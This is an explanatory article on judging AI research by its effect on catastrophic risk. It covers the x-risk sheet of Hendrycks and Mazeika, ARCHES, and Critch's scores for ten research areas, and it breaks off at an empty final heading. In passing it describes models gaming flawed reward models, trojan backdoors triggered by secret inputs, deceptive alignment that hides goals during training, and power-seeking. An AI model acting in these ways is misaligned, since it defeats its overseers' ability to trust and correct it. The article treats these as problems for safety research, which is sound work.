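# Assessing AI research by its contribution to existential and catastrophic risk

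## What does it mean to assess AI research for its effect on catastrophic risk?

Some researchers judge work in artificial intelligence by whether it makes a catastrophe from AI more or less likely. They assess single papers, whole areas of study, and benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. The practice is young and its methods are rough. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) considered how each of twenty-nine directions for technical research might help human survival and what harm it might also do, and they described their method as "highly rudimentary". They noted that computer scientists did not usually write about the damage their inventions could cause. They quoted a 2018 statement from a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, that compared the field to a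 medical profession that wrote only about the benefits of its treatments and ignored the side effects. The group wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers discuss harms as well as benefits.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do this, and so would a world in which people survive but have no way back to a good future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) arrived at the category in *Existential Risks* by sorting risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A recession in one country is neither, and a world war fought with conventional weapons is global but not terminal, because humanity could eventually recover. "Catastrophic risk" is the wider term for any risk of very large-scale harm, including such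 a war, whether or not humanity could recover.

Writers differ on which risks to count. Critch and Krueger considered only extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. In a survey of research areas from the same year, Critch included any risk at least comparable to extinction in moral significance. This choice affects how research is judged. Under Bostrom's definition, but not under one limited to extinction, a permanent halt to technological development would itself be an existential disaster, so an assessor who adopts Bostrom's definition cannot assume that slowing all research is safe.

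Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a superintelligent system whose makers mistakenly give it the wrong goals. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives a longer list of risks from AI, including malicious use of AI as a weapon, people losing know-how as they hand more work to machines, and systems that deceive their operators or seek power. It also notes that some estimates at the time put existential risk from AI over the next century at a single-digit percentage. An assessor needs to judge whether a piece of research raises or lowers that probability, and roughly by how much compared with other work, but doesn't need a settled figure for the probability itself.

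Judgements of risk depend on what people know when they make them. Before the first atomic test, some feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real existential risk at the time because nobody could then be sure. Similarly, an assessor has to judge a paper by the evidence that existed when it came out, and a lucky outcome does not show that publishing it was wise.

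### Capabilities, alignment and safety research

General capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and accuracy, are a model's abilities across typical tasks. The definition is limited to typical tasks because no system can do well on every task that a mathematician could define. Alignment means getting a system to do what its principal (the person or institution it acts for) wants. Critch distinguishes intent alignment, where the system tries to do this, from impact alignment, where it succeeds.

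AI safety is broader than alignment and covers risks of every size, from a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian to human extinction. Critch objects to using "AI safety" to mean only extinction risk, and also doubts that alignment is enough for humanity to survive. Most alignment work concerns one person and one system, but a society will contain many of both, and systems that each obey their owners could still do enormous damage collectively.

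Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into four kinds, which they tie to a formula from the study of industrial accidents:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs stand loosely for interaction. A driver can cut the risk of a crash by slowing down (less hazard), choosing safer roads (less exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (less vulnerability). In AI, robustness research lowers vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research lowers exposure by detecting problems such as misuse or hidden functions in a model. Alignment research targets the hazard in the model, while systemic safety research addresses the model's surroundings, such as how well institutions make decisions about AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide the product by the ability to cope afterwards. If people lost control of a powerful system, that ability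 might be zero, and the risk would have no upper limit.

This scheme sorts research by what its authors are trying to do, but an assessment has to determine whether they succeed and what else their work causes.

### From a paper to a risk

A research paper affects catastrophic risk only through what other people later build with it, so assessing it is less direct than testing a finished model. An evaluator can ask a model for help with a nerve agent and read the answer.

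Suppose a team publishes a way of training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, by pairing dangerous questions with refusals and adjusting the model until it is likely to refuse. If the big developers adopt the method, someone planning a poisoning gets less help. How much less depends on facts outside the paper: whether the refusals survive cleverly disguised questions, and whether people who have a copy of the model can train the refusals away. A company might also feel safe enough to release a stronger model sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss this concern that safety work leads to false confidence and earlier deployment. They considered it a problem for later, because many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort that could inspire such confidence.

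Suppose another team finds a way to train a model to the same standard with half the computation. A developer can keep the savings or spend them on a stronger model, and competition favours the stronger model. More groups can also afford to build something dangerous. But the same discovery helps a university safety lab with little money, and more efficient methods sometimes improve safety too. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from data that no person has labelled. It can make models more accurate and reduce the data they need, and it can also improve several measures of robustness and monitoring. A paper's topic is therefore a poor guide to whether the work raises or lowers risk, and an even poorer guide to how much.

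Many of the ways a paper can affect catastrophic risk are indirect. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against demanding that every author show how their work would directly prevent a disaster, because accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause. A paper can help by making a safety feature cheaper, or by addressing safety early in a system's development, when about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur according to a report for the US Department of Defense that they cite. Critch describes a route through law, in which scientists publish a working method early so that companies can no longer dismiss a demand as unworkable. Governments seldom require what looks technically impossible, and companies can more easily dismiss a demand when the necessary techniques are ten years away than when they are one year away.

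There is a price for admitting indirect effects, which is that an ingenious author can find one for almost anything.

Scale also complicates the assessment. Critch imagines an operation involving AI that happens a million times, a modest number in a world of billions of people. To be even 55% sure that none of them ends in disaster, one has to be about 99.99994% sure, on average, that each one won't. A method that looks safe in a paper's thousand trials may therefore be far from safe enough when others use it far more times.

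### Differential progress

Most of these assessments rest on an idea that Bostrom set out in 2002, that people can influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, even when they can't prevent them. Bostrom thought it is probably impossible to prevent a technology that promises large profits and that many independent powers could develop. A ban that is sometimes broken is good enough for some technologies, but not for a self-replicating weapon, because a single breach could end humanity.

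The resulting policy, which Bostrom named "differential technological development", is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards posed by other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. A technology that helps attack and defence equally is, with some exceptions, neutral. "Differential progress" is a shorter name for the same idea, that protective technology should advance faster than dangerous technology.

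In a 2002 paper, Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that the world would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other threats, particularly destructive nanotechnology. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite that paper but apply the idea of favoring some technologies over others within AI research, where they treat safety as the protective technology. In their example, a researcher starts from model A and could move to model B, which scores better on some safety measure but is otherwise no more capable, or to model C, which scores better on safety and is also more capable across the board. They argue that B is the clearer gain because extra capability can either prevent harm or cause it. They therefore recommend that safety researchers improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and that the more cautious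 avoid adding to general capabilities at all.

Protective and dangerous work are harder to separate in AI than in biology. A funder can usually tell whether a laboratory is making a vaccine or a weaponised virus, but in AI the protective property and the dangerous ability often sit in the same model and come out of the same training run. Even in biology the separation sometimes fails, and Bostrom's own paper gives an example. Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus to control mice produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones, and the work soon appeared in the open literature. Anyone judging the project by its aim, which was pest control, would have approved it.

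### Three estimates

The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. For catastrophic risk, that comes to

Effect = P(catastrophe without the work) − P(catastrophe with the work)

where a positive number means that the work helped. Nobody can observe either probability. An assessor has to get at the difference by estimating how far the work reduces some hazard, how far it speeds up dangerous capability, and what would have happened anyway. The last of these is the baseline from which to measure the other two, and it can shrink both of them to almost nothing.

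Suppose a new refusal method stops thirty of every hundred harmful requests that chatbots now answer, and a rival group already at work would have published a similar method six months later that stopped twenty-five. The first team can take credit for stopping thirty per hundred during those six months, but only five per hundred after that. The same reasoning applies to the cheaper training method. If two other laboratories were about to find it, the harm in publishing is a few months' head start for everyone who uses it. An author who excuses a harm because someone else would have caused it must also reduce the claimed benefits for the same reason.

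Commercial demand is the most common reason to expect that an advance would have happened anyway. Critch argues that companies will pay for progress on robustness whatever safety researchers do, because they cannot sell products that break whenever conditions change slightly. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise tell safety researchers to leave general capabilities to everyone else, as the topic is "obviously not neglected". This argument is awkward for them, because if so many people are advancing capabilities that one more contribution hardly matters, then a safety paper that advances them by accident hardly matters either.

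Assessors also need a baseline for safety metrics that improve on their own as models get better. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot image classifiers' accuracy against their skill at anomaly detection, the ability to flag an input unlike anything in the training data, and the two tend to rise together. A new technique that improves anomaly detection only by improving accuracy leaves the model no safer than it would have become by default. Other techniques improve anomaly detection with little change in accuracy, and these get credit for improving safety.

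These assessments are imprecise. Critch and Krueger thought it very difficult to predict whether a given research direction would increase the risk to society, and more promising to steer the work as it progresses. They discussed possible side effects for every direction they covered, and remarked that leaving out each direction with a possible bad side effect would have produced "a very empty document".

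This question is more urgent in 2026 because AI does a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR also found that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A paper that improves such systems speeds up later research on both safety and capabilities,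 so things that would have happened anyway happen sooner.

### Papers, areas and benchmarks

The main tool for assessing a single paper is the x-risk sheet, a form of fifteen questions that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed for authors to answer about their own work. Experts score or rank research areas, which Critch defines as topics on which groups of people already work and write up results. To assess a benchmark, researchers calculate how closely models' results on it correlate with their general ability. A strong correlation is a warning sign of safetywashing, the presentation of capability gains as progress on safety.

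Papers need to be assessed separately from the research area they belong to. Critch thinks that an arbitrary contribution to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they decide, is not necessarily helpful, but that one aimed at a real ethical problem could be extremely helpful. Benchmarks need scrutiny of their own because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika observe, a good one can get a large research community working on the same goal. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, everyone who competes on it works toward the wrong goal.

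## How can a single paper be checked for its effect on existential risk?

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the x-risk sheet as an appendix to safety papers. Its questions are based on an approach to accidents that engineers developed for chemical plants, aircraft and other dangerous systems.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The equation Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability comes from this tradition. Nobody can use it to calculate a numerical risk, so it works more like a checklist. An author who claims to have made AI safer has to explain which term the work lowers, and how.

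Robustness research lowers vulnerability. Developers may train a powerful system to score well with a second AI model that stands in for human judgement. If the second model has flaws, the system may learn to exploit them by doing things that score well but nobody wants. Making the second model harder to exploit limits the damage, though it doesn't remove the hazard. Monitoring research lowers exposure, for example by finding trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a model displays only when its input contains a secret trigger. An operator who finds the trojan in time can keep the model out of use.

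Alignment research lowers the hazard in the model itself. For example, a developer might penalise an agent for acquiring more power than its task requires. Systemic safety research can affect all three terms from outside the model. Better defences against hacking make a dangerous model harder to steal and reduce the chance that a cyberattack starts a conflict between great powers.

Hendrycks and Mazeika want research of all four kinds because one layer of protection can stop what another lets through, an approach engineers call defence in depth. The kinds overlap. For example, anomaly detection belongs to monitoring, but they say it can also reveal new hazards and trigger a fail-safe when a model encounters an unfamiliar situation.

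The longer version of the equation divides by the ability to cope, which makes the risk of any existential catastrophe infinite. That version is a poor way to compare papers, because a paper that halved the hazard would still leave the risk infinite and so would seem to have achieved nothing. An assessor has to use the probability of a catastrophe instead.

### Nines of reliability

For probabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a unit from the mathematician Terence Tao. If p is the probability that things go well, the number of nines of reliability is

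k = −log10(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% is one nine, and 99.99% is four nines. The number can be fractional. A monitor that stops 99.5% of attacks fails with probability 0.005, so it has about 2.3 nines. The 99.99994% confidence in Critch's example is about 6.2 nines.

Each extra nine divides the probability of failure by ten. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1% every year, which is two nines, humanity would last about a hundred years on average. With three nines it would last about a thousand years, and with four about ten thousand. Hendrycks and Mazeika infer that extra nines remain very valuable however many there are already, which is true for someone who cares about the whole future. Over a single century, the chance of survival is about 37% with two nines, 90% with three and 99% with four. A fifth nine therefore adds little for someone who cares only about that century.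 The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk never changes, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

Nines of reliability add up when safeguards fail independently. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten for unrelated reasons, together they miss one in a hundred, which raises reliability from one nine (90%) to two (99%). If they miss the same attacks, the second monitor adds nothing. The value of a new safeguard therefore depends on which other safeguards developers will use alongside it, and its inventors may know very little about that.

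### Direct and diffuse effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask authors to consider diffuse factors as well as direct effects, because accidents rarely have a single root cause. Diffuse factors are conditions that make many different accidents more or less likely, such as the safety team's budget, pressure from competitors, and how well informed an organisation's leaders are. They also include safety culture, meaning the attitudes of the people who build a system. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers safety culture the most important thing to fix.

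Alarm fatigue is a simple case. Operators who see too many false alarms begin to ignore the real ones. A paper that makes an anomaly detector more accurate can therefore prevent accidents of many kinds, even if no one could name any of them in advance.

Diffuse effects matter even more when the dangerous systems don't exist yet. The designers of many early internet protocols gave little thought to security, and people still deal with the consequences. Hendrycks and Mazeika also quote the economist Milton Friedman, who observed that what people do in a crisis depends on which ideas are already available. A safety method that goes unused for years may still be ready for regulators to require after an accident.

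### The fifteen questions

Seven of the questions call for written answers, and the other eight have a box to tick.

In questions 1 to 4, authors make the case for their paper. They explain how the work is meant to reduce existential risk, preferably with likely objections and what would change their minds (question 1). They list the hazards or failures that it affects directly (question 2) and the diffuse factors that it improves (question 3). They also describe a future in which this line of research prevents a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or at least does a great deal of good (question 4). Question 4 is meant to separate work that could avert a catastrophe from work that is merely beneficial.

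Question 9 is about how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. In question 10, authors name a way in which their work could speed up general capabilities or bring a catastrophe closer. Question 15 is for remaining doubts, and the answers in the worked examples mostly explain why a box is ticked or empty.

A tick generally counts against the paper.

| Box | Authors tick it if | What a tick suggests |
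|---|---|---|
| 5. Result fragility | the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, lack a demonstration on leading-edge tasks or models, or are very sensitive to training settings | the work is less likely to influence real systems |
| 6. Problem difficulty | no practical system could plausibly do the task much better than people | human-level AI may make the work obsolete |
| 7. Human unreliability | the approach depends heavily on hand-crafted features, expert supervision or human reliability | the approach will not scale, or human error will defeat it |
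| 8. Competitive pressures | the approach costs a lot of general capability or economic value | developers will not adopt it unless regulators insist |
| 11. General tasks | the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study | a capabilities externality |
| 12. General goals | the work helps with any of a long list of goals, including prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning and helpfulness | a capabilities externality |
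| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | in people, general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill | the skill may be part of general intelligence |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | safety improves along with other capabilities, or because of them | a relatively large capabilities externality |

Box 7 rests on two maxims. The first is computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods that use more computation tend to outperform methods with human knowledge built in. The second is Gilb's law, that any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable. Box 5 reflects a preference for experiments. Hendrycks and Mazeika think plausible ideas are so common in machine learning that an untested one is worth little. They also expect regulators in an emergency to need methods that already work, and they doubt that theorists can foresee how a complex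 system will fail. But they accept that abstract work can clarify goals and reveal possible failures.

The answers do not produce a total score. The form includes a warning that no single response settles whether a paper is relevant to existential risk. Counting ticks would make little sense because boxes 5 to 8 concern whether the benefit will ever occur, while boxes 11 to 14 concern harm that may come with it. An empty box is also ambiguous because it can mean that the answer is no or, under the form's instructions, that the question doesn't apply.

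The sheet covers an assessor's three estimates unevenly. Questions 1 to 4 help with the hazard and 9 to 14 with capability, but only box 6 bears on the baseline, and the only rival it covers is a future human-level AI. Authors don't have to consider whether another group was about to publish the same result, or give a probability or the size of any effect. Elsewhere in their paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on both a safety metric and indicators of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The sheet does not require authors to report either measurement.

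### Adversarial training, question by question

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers. One of them is a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues about adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image very slightly and the model misidentifies it. The remedy, adversarial training, repeats two steps. The trainer searches for the small change that does the most damage, then adjusts the model until it gets the altered image right. In symbols, the trainer looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average, over many images x with correct labels y, of

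max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of Loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ is the change to the image, ε is the largest change allowed, and the subscript p indicates how the size of the change is measured.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for the paper (question 1) by comparing an advanced system pursuing a flawed goal to an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Such a system would look for every weakness in the measure people gave it to optimise. They concede that tiny changes to pixels may have nothing to do with such weaknesses, but they expect the training method to carry over once somebody finds a suitable way to measure the changes that matter. The direct effects they list (2) include fewer vulnerabilities and less gaming of goals, and the diffuse effects (3) include cheaper safety features and monitoring tools that are harder to attack. In their scenario (4), an AI with power over human lives finds a way to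 score well without doing what people want.

They tick boxes 6 and 8. They don't explain box 6, but the likely reason is that these tiny changes barely affect people, which leaves little room to do better than humans. A human-level system might also be as hard to fool as people are, without any special training. They say they ticked box 8 because adversarial training makes a model less accurate on ordinary images, takes considerably more computation and is harder to implement, so most people who use image classifiers in practice do without it. Researchers are trying to reduce these drawbacks.

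In their answer to question 9, Hendrycks and Mazeika count the loss of accuracy in the paper's favour, because a method that raises robustness while lowering capability clearly improves the balance between them. For question 10, they report that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. They regard this as a one-off gain that was not part of the 2018 paper, and leave boxes 11 and 12 empty.

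### The other example sheets

Two of the remaining examples are papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote with others. Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text adventure games in which actions carry moral labels, so researchers can measure how often an agent behaves badly. Under question 10, the authors admit that they modified a widely used software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently so they could run their experiments in reasonable time, which contributed to capabilities research. They still left box 12 empty because other tools already offered similar speedups. This counterfactual argument is fair, but they don't apply it to the benefits by asking how soon someone else would have built a similar set of games.

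Outlier Exposure trains anomaly detectors on a wide variety of odd examples, which makes them better at noticing new kinds of anomaly. Such detectors could flag the misuse of AI or the development of a weapon. The authors point out that the detectors could also help a totalitarian regime entrench itself. This is a serious risk, because a regime that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. The authors judge that the benefits outweigh this risk, but they don't estimate the size of either. They tick only box 13, noting that people vary in how well they spot anomalies.

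One objection to Neural Cleanse, a method for finding and removing trojans, is that it might lead armed forces to trust AI more and turn it into weapons. Hendrycks and Mazeika respond that armed forces would have strong incentives to weaponize AI anyway.

The fifth example is a mathematical paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which proves that ideal agents tend to acquire power in a broad class of settings. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer question 10 with "N/A". This is hard to accept, because they observe elsewhere that some people would have reasons to build power-seeking systems, and a precise definition of power might help those people. They also leave box 5 empty, although one of the conditions for ticking it is that nobody has demonstrated the findings on leading-edge tasks or models. They may have thought that this condition doesn't apply to a proof, but readers can't tell that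 from the empty box.

Hendrycks and Mazeika chose all five papers as examples of work that reduces risk. Only one of the twenty boxes about capabilities on these sheets is ticked. They give no example of a paper that increases risk, and they report no test of whether two people would complete the same sheet the same way.

### The cost of safety

A method that makes models much less capable gets a tick in box 8. A method that makes them more capable does badly on question 9 and is likely to get ticks in boxes 11 to 14. Only methods that leave capability roughly unchanged avoid both problems.

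Box 8 is compatible with the later questions because it is about whether anyone will use the method, and they are about what else happens if people do. A safeguard has to be adopted to prevent anything, but it can still have harmful side effects even if everyone adopts it. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a tick in box 8 as evidence that a method isn't viable without firm regulation. Someone who expects firm regulation can therefore mostly ignore the tick, and should think better of methods with large trade-offs, such as adversarial training.

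Safety work that customers will pay for is harder to assess. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) presented a benchmark for automated red teaming, which uses software to search for prompts that make a model misbehave. In their answer to question 10, they warned that such tools could make AI systems more reliable, which would give companies a stronger economic reason to let AI act autonomously. They believed that the contribution to preventing misuse outweighed this risk. The same commercial appeal that would let an author leave box 8 empty could make such a tool dangerous, and the author could truthfully leave every other box empty too.

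### Can authors judge their own papers?

Researchers usually believe in their own safety papers, and may hope the papers will help them get a grant or a job. In an online discussion of the sheet, one critic compared it to the safety questionnaires that psychology students complete before running an experiment. The critic recalled that most students did what they had already planned and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. The deeper objection was that, at this level of abstraction, one can find some way in which almost any AI paper helps with existential risk, whether or not it really does. If sheets became common, researchers with nothing to contribute on safety would feel pressure to claim otherwise, and safetywashing would increase.

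The critic's example was the sheet attached to *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), in which Zou, Xiao and colleagues reasoned that better forecasts would improve institutions' decisions, better decisions would make conflict less likely, and less conflict would reduce the pressure to turn AI into weapons. The critic had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions about AI, and had left because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment.

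In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) present 4,157 multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers can use the questions to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. Li, Pan and colleagues claim that removing it would directly make it harder for people with bad intentions to cause a catastrophe. They also argue for a diffuse effect through a longer causal chain, in which fewer cyberattacks by unskilled attackers would reduce economic and political instability, then the risk of war between great powers, and finally the risk of an existential catastrophe.

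Every step is plausible, but the authors don't indicate how strong any of them is. Suppose, for illustration, that each step passes on a tenth of the previous reduction. If cyberattacks fell by 10%, instability would fall by 1%, the risk of great-power war by 0.1%, and the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.01%. Even that might be worthwhile when the stakes are so high. But one could make the same case for thousands of papers, and a reader can't use the sheet to tell them from a paper whose effect is a hundred times larger.

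The best reply, from someone who worked for Hendrycks, was that researchers will exaggerate whether or not they fill in a form, and can do so more easily in conversations with funders, where they can adjust the story for each listener. A sheet commits them to one version in print. If their paper is mainly about capabilities, they must either admit it or construct a contorted argument that others can attack. Since everyone answers the same questions, they also can't choose which points to discuss. The respondent envisaged sheets only for papers that claim to be about safety or whose authors want safety funding, so other researchers would face no new pressure.

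This works well for specific answers. Anyone who knows the software could check whether other tools already made GPT-2 as fast as the Jiminy Cricket team did. It works badly for a claim that better forecasting will make war less likely, because no critic could show that claim to be false. The reply also depends on reviewers and funders reading the sheets critically and challenging wrong answers. If they don't, a sheet only promotes the paper it is supposed to assess.

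### Who has used the sheet

At least six papers since June 2022 have included a sheet. Hendrycks and Mazeika both co-authored four of them: the forecasting paper, *HarmBench*, *The WMDP Benchmark*, and *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which is about reading and changing a model's internal representations. In the sheet for *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues argued that their method adds little to general capabilities because it only nudges the behaviour of a fixed model. They also wrote that the method could do harm by making people less worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding other goals. Developers or countries might then race harder. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika had considered this false confidence a problem for later.

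The other two sheets come from outside this group, and they suggest that authors understand the questions differently. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests AI systems by looking for answers that contradict each other, a method meant for cases where nobody can tell whether the answers are correct. In one experiment, the researchers made criminal cases more or less severe and asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the decision moved in the wrong direction, so a defendant could have done better with a worse record.

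They answered "Not applicable" to the question about direct effects because their tests detect unsafe systems but don't make any system safe. Yet Hendrycks and Mazeika had listed detecting misuse and colluding AI systems as direct effects in the sheet for Outlier Exposure. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, Hou and Green (2023) claimed a direct effect for an ethical framework that relates the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world, though it is much further from any particular system. They argued that the framework clarifies what any real solution would require, then wrote under question 3 that its main effect is diffuse.

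Researchers also interpret the tick-boxes differently. The consistency researchers ticked box 7 because people had written most of their tests. People had also created and labelled the Jiminy Cricket games, but box 7 is empty on that paper's sheet, on the grounds that the methods don't depend on human reliability once they are running. Both readings are defensible, and a funder comparing the two sheets would see a difference that may not exist.

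An assessor would learn more from some results in the consistency paper than from a ticked box. The researchers prompted models to consider the opposite of each forecasting question before answering. GPT-3.5 still gave strongly inconsistent probabilities for a question and its negation 37% of the time, compared with 3% for the more capable GPT-4. On a test based on Bayes' rule, which links the probabilities of related events, GPT-4 was strongly inconsistent 69% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5. Some kinds of consistency may therefore improve by default as models become more capable, while others may not.

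The same paper is also the best evidence that thinking about these questions can change what researchers publish. Its authors wrote in answer to question 9 that they had intentionally removed all ideas for improving AI capabilities from the paper. They might have done so even without the sheet, but few authors report such a decision.

The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, held at a leading machine-learning conference, gave this kind of analysis some outside encouragement. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Entrants had to engage with existing arguments about the risks or about strategies for reducing them. Even so, the sheet never became a routine part of safety papers. The most recent of the six is from March 2024, and no sheet from 2025 or 2026 has been found, though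 one in an appendix is easy to miss.

The principle behind questions 9 to 14 has lasted longer. In *AI Safety Research*, a list that runs to September 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, commits not to pursue safety gains that come from improving a model's general capabilities. The list also contains tests of general ability, such as Humanity's Last Exam. Measuring capability is different from increasing it, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that a good benchmark draws researchers toward the task it measures, so a strict reader might want a sheet for Humanity's Last Exam too.

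## How have whole research areas been scored and ranked?

The x-risk sheet suits a finished paper. A student choosing a thesis topic or a foundation planning its grants has to compare whole research areas before the papers exist. Since 2020, researchers have offered them a catalogue of research directions, two tables of personal scores and a survey of experts. The scores conflict on some of the best-known areas in AI safety.

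### ARCHES and prepotence

Critch and Krueger alone assessed the twenty-nine research directions in ARCHES, and they gave no scores. For each direction, they considered the benefits and dangers, offered an analogy to explain why it might matter, and listed existing work to build on.

Critch and Krueger were mainly concerned with prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and people would be unable to stop it. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group where Critch worked, announced the report in 2020, it described prepotence as a weaker property than superintelligence and likely to appear sooner. Thousands of automated mines, factories and power stations might be prepotent together even if none of them was very intelligent. Critch and Krueger thought a prepotent technology would probably be fatal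 to humanity unless its makers took great care, because people can survive only in a narrow range of physical conditions and most large changes to the planet would push conditions outside that range.

Someone who worries about prepotence has reason to study how multiple AI systems and people affect each other, as well as how to control a single system. ARCHES describes how a research direction might help or backfire, but it does not recommend which one to choose.

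### Critch's scores for ten areas

Later in 2020, Critch scored ten existing research areas. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and wrote that he had deferred very little to other researchers.

All scores are out of ten. Helpfulness is how valuable an area's likely results are for existential safety, including results that other people use for other purposes. Educational value is how much a researcher who worries about existential risk would gain from learning about the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thought necessary, so a popular area can still be neglected.

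| Area | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | keeping systems reliable when conditions differ from training | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | the mathematics of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | training many agents to interact | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
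| Preference learning | inferring what people want | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | avoiding unintended damage during a task | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | how people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | making a model's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | making automated decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
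| Computational social choice | algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The areas range roughly from a single system on its own to many systems serving many people, and those involving more systems and people tend to have higher helpfulness scores. Critch expected most existential risk to come from the complicated behaviour of many interacting agents.

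He gave out-of-distribution robustness 1/10, mainly because companies can't sell unreliable products and so will use any progress in robustness to deploy more AI sooner. He also thought that researchers in this area rarely think about society and so can't see the consequences of what they help to build.

Preference learning got the same score. Critch thought it would most likely be used to model consumers well enough to sell them products and advertisements. He extended the argument to alignment in general, because he thought progress there speeds up the release of powerful systems and leaves less time to negotiate treaties about their use. He expected this view to be unpopular. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored little better, because he thought companies would probably use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines. He liked its work on cooperation between machines best, but thought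 even that might help machines cooperate without people.

### The argument from governance demands

The high scores rest largely on what Critch calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society. Examples are demands that AI be fair and that it not cause human extinction. A company that meets such a demand proves that it can be met, even if competitors have said otherwise. Researchers can prove this earlier by publishing methods that work, which is the route through law described above. Critch considered publishing such methods the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety, and insisted that researchers not exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

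Interpretability and fairness research met demands that already existed in 2020, while Critch expected the demand for computational social choice to come later. He expected companies to sell obedient and very powerful AI systems widely, after which events would move too fast for people to monitor. Algorithms would then have to hold other algorithms accountable, and someone would need to have worked out beforehand how those algorithms should combine the wishes of millions of people.

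Critch gave interpretability 8/10 for three reasons. Developers who understand their systems will misjudge them less often. Outsiders can hold a company responsible for how a system makes decisions, perhaps before it does any damage. And countries that can inspect each other's AI may find it easier to sign treaties, which he thought might be the most important use.

Critch argued for accountability by comparing technology companies with pharmaceutical companies, which need certification to make synthetic viruses, must follow standard safety procedures and must accept outside audits. In 2020, a technology company could develop almost any algorithm in private. Critch hoped that researchers who were uneasy about models as black boxes would become uneasy about companies as black boxes too. This is a thin basis for a joint top score, since that change of attitude may never happen. He also argued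 that even if it didn't, automated checks on AI services would be useful in an economy full of such services.

One commenter under the post objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless. For example, established companies often capture their regulators and get rules that burden new competitors more than themselves. Critch replied that an imperfect law such as the European Union's data protection regulation is still valuable because it starts a process in which the public decides what companies may do. But he agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. The 8/10 therefore applies to accountability research that serves legitimate demands, and an assessor would still have to work out which demands are legitimate.

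### Does robustness research make AI safer, or only bring it sooner?

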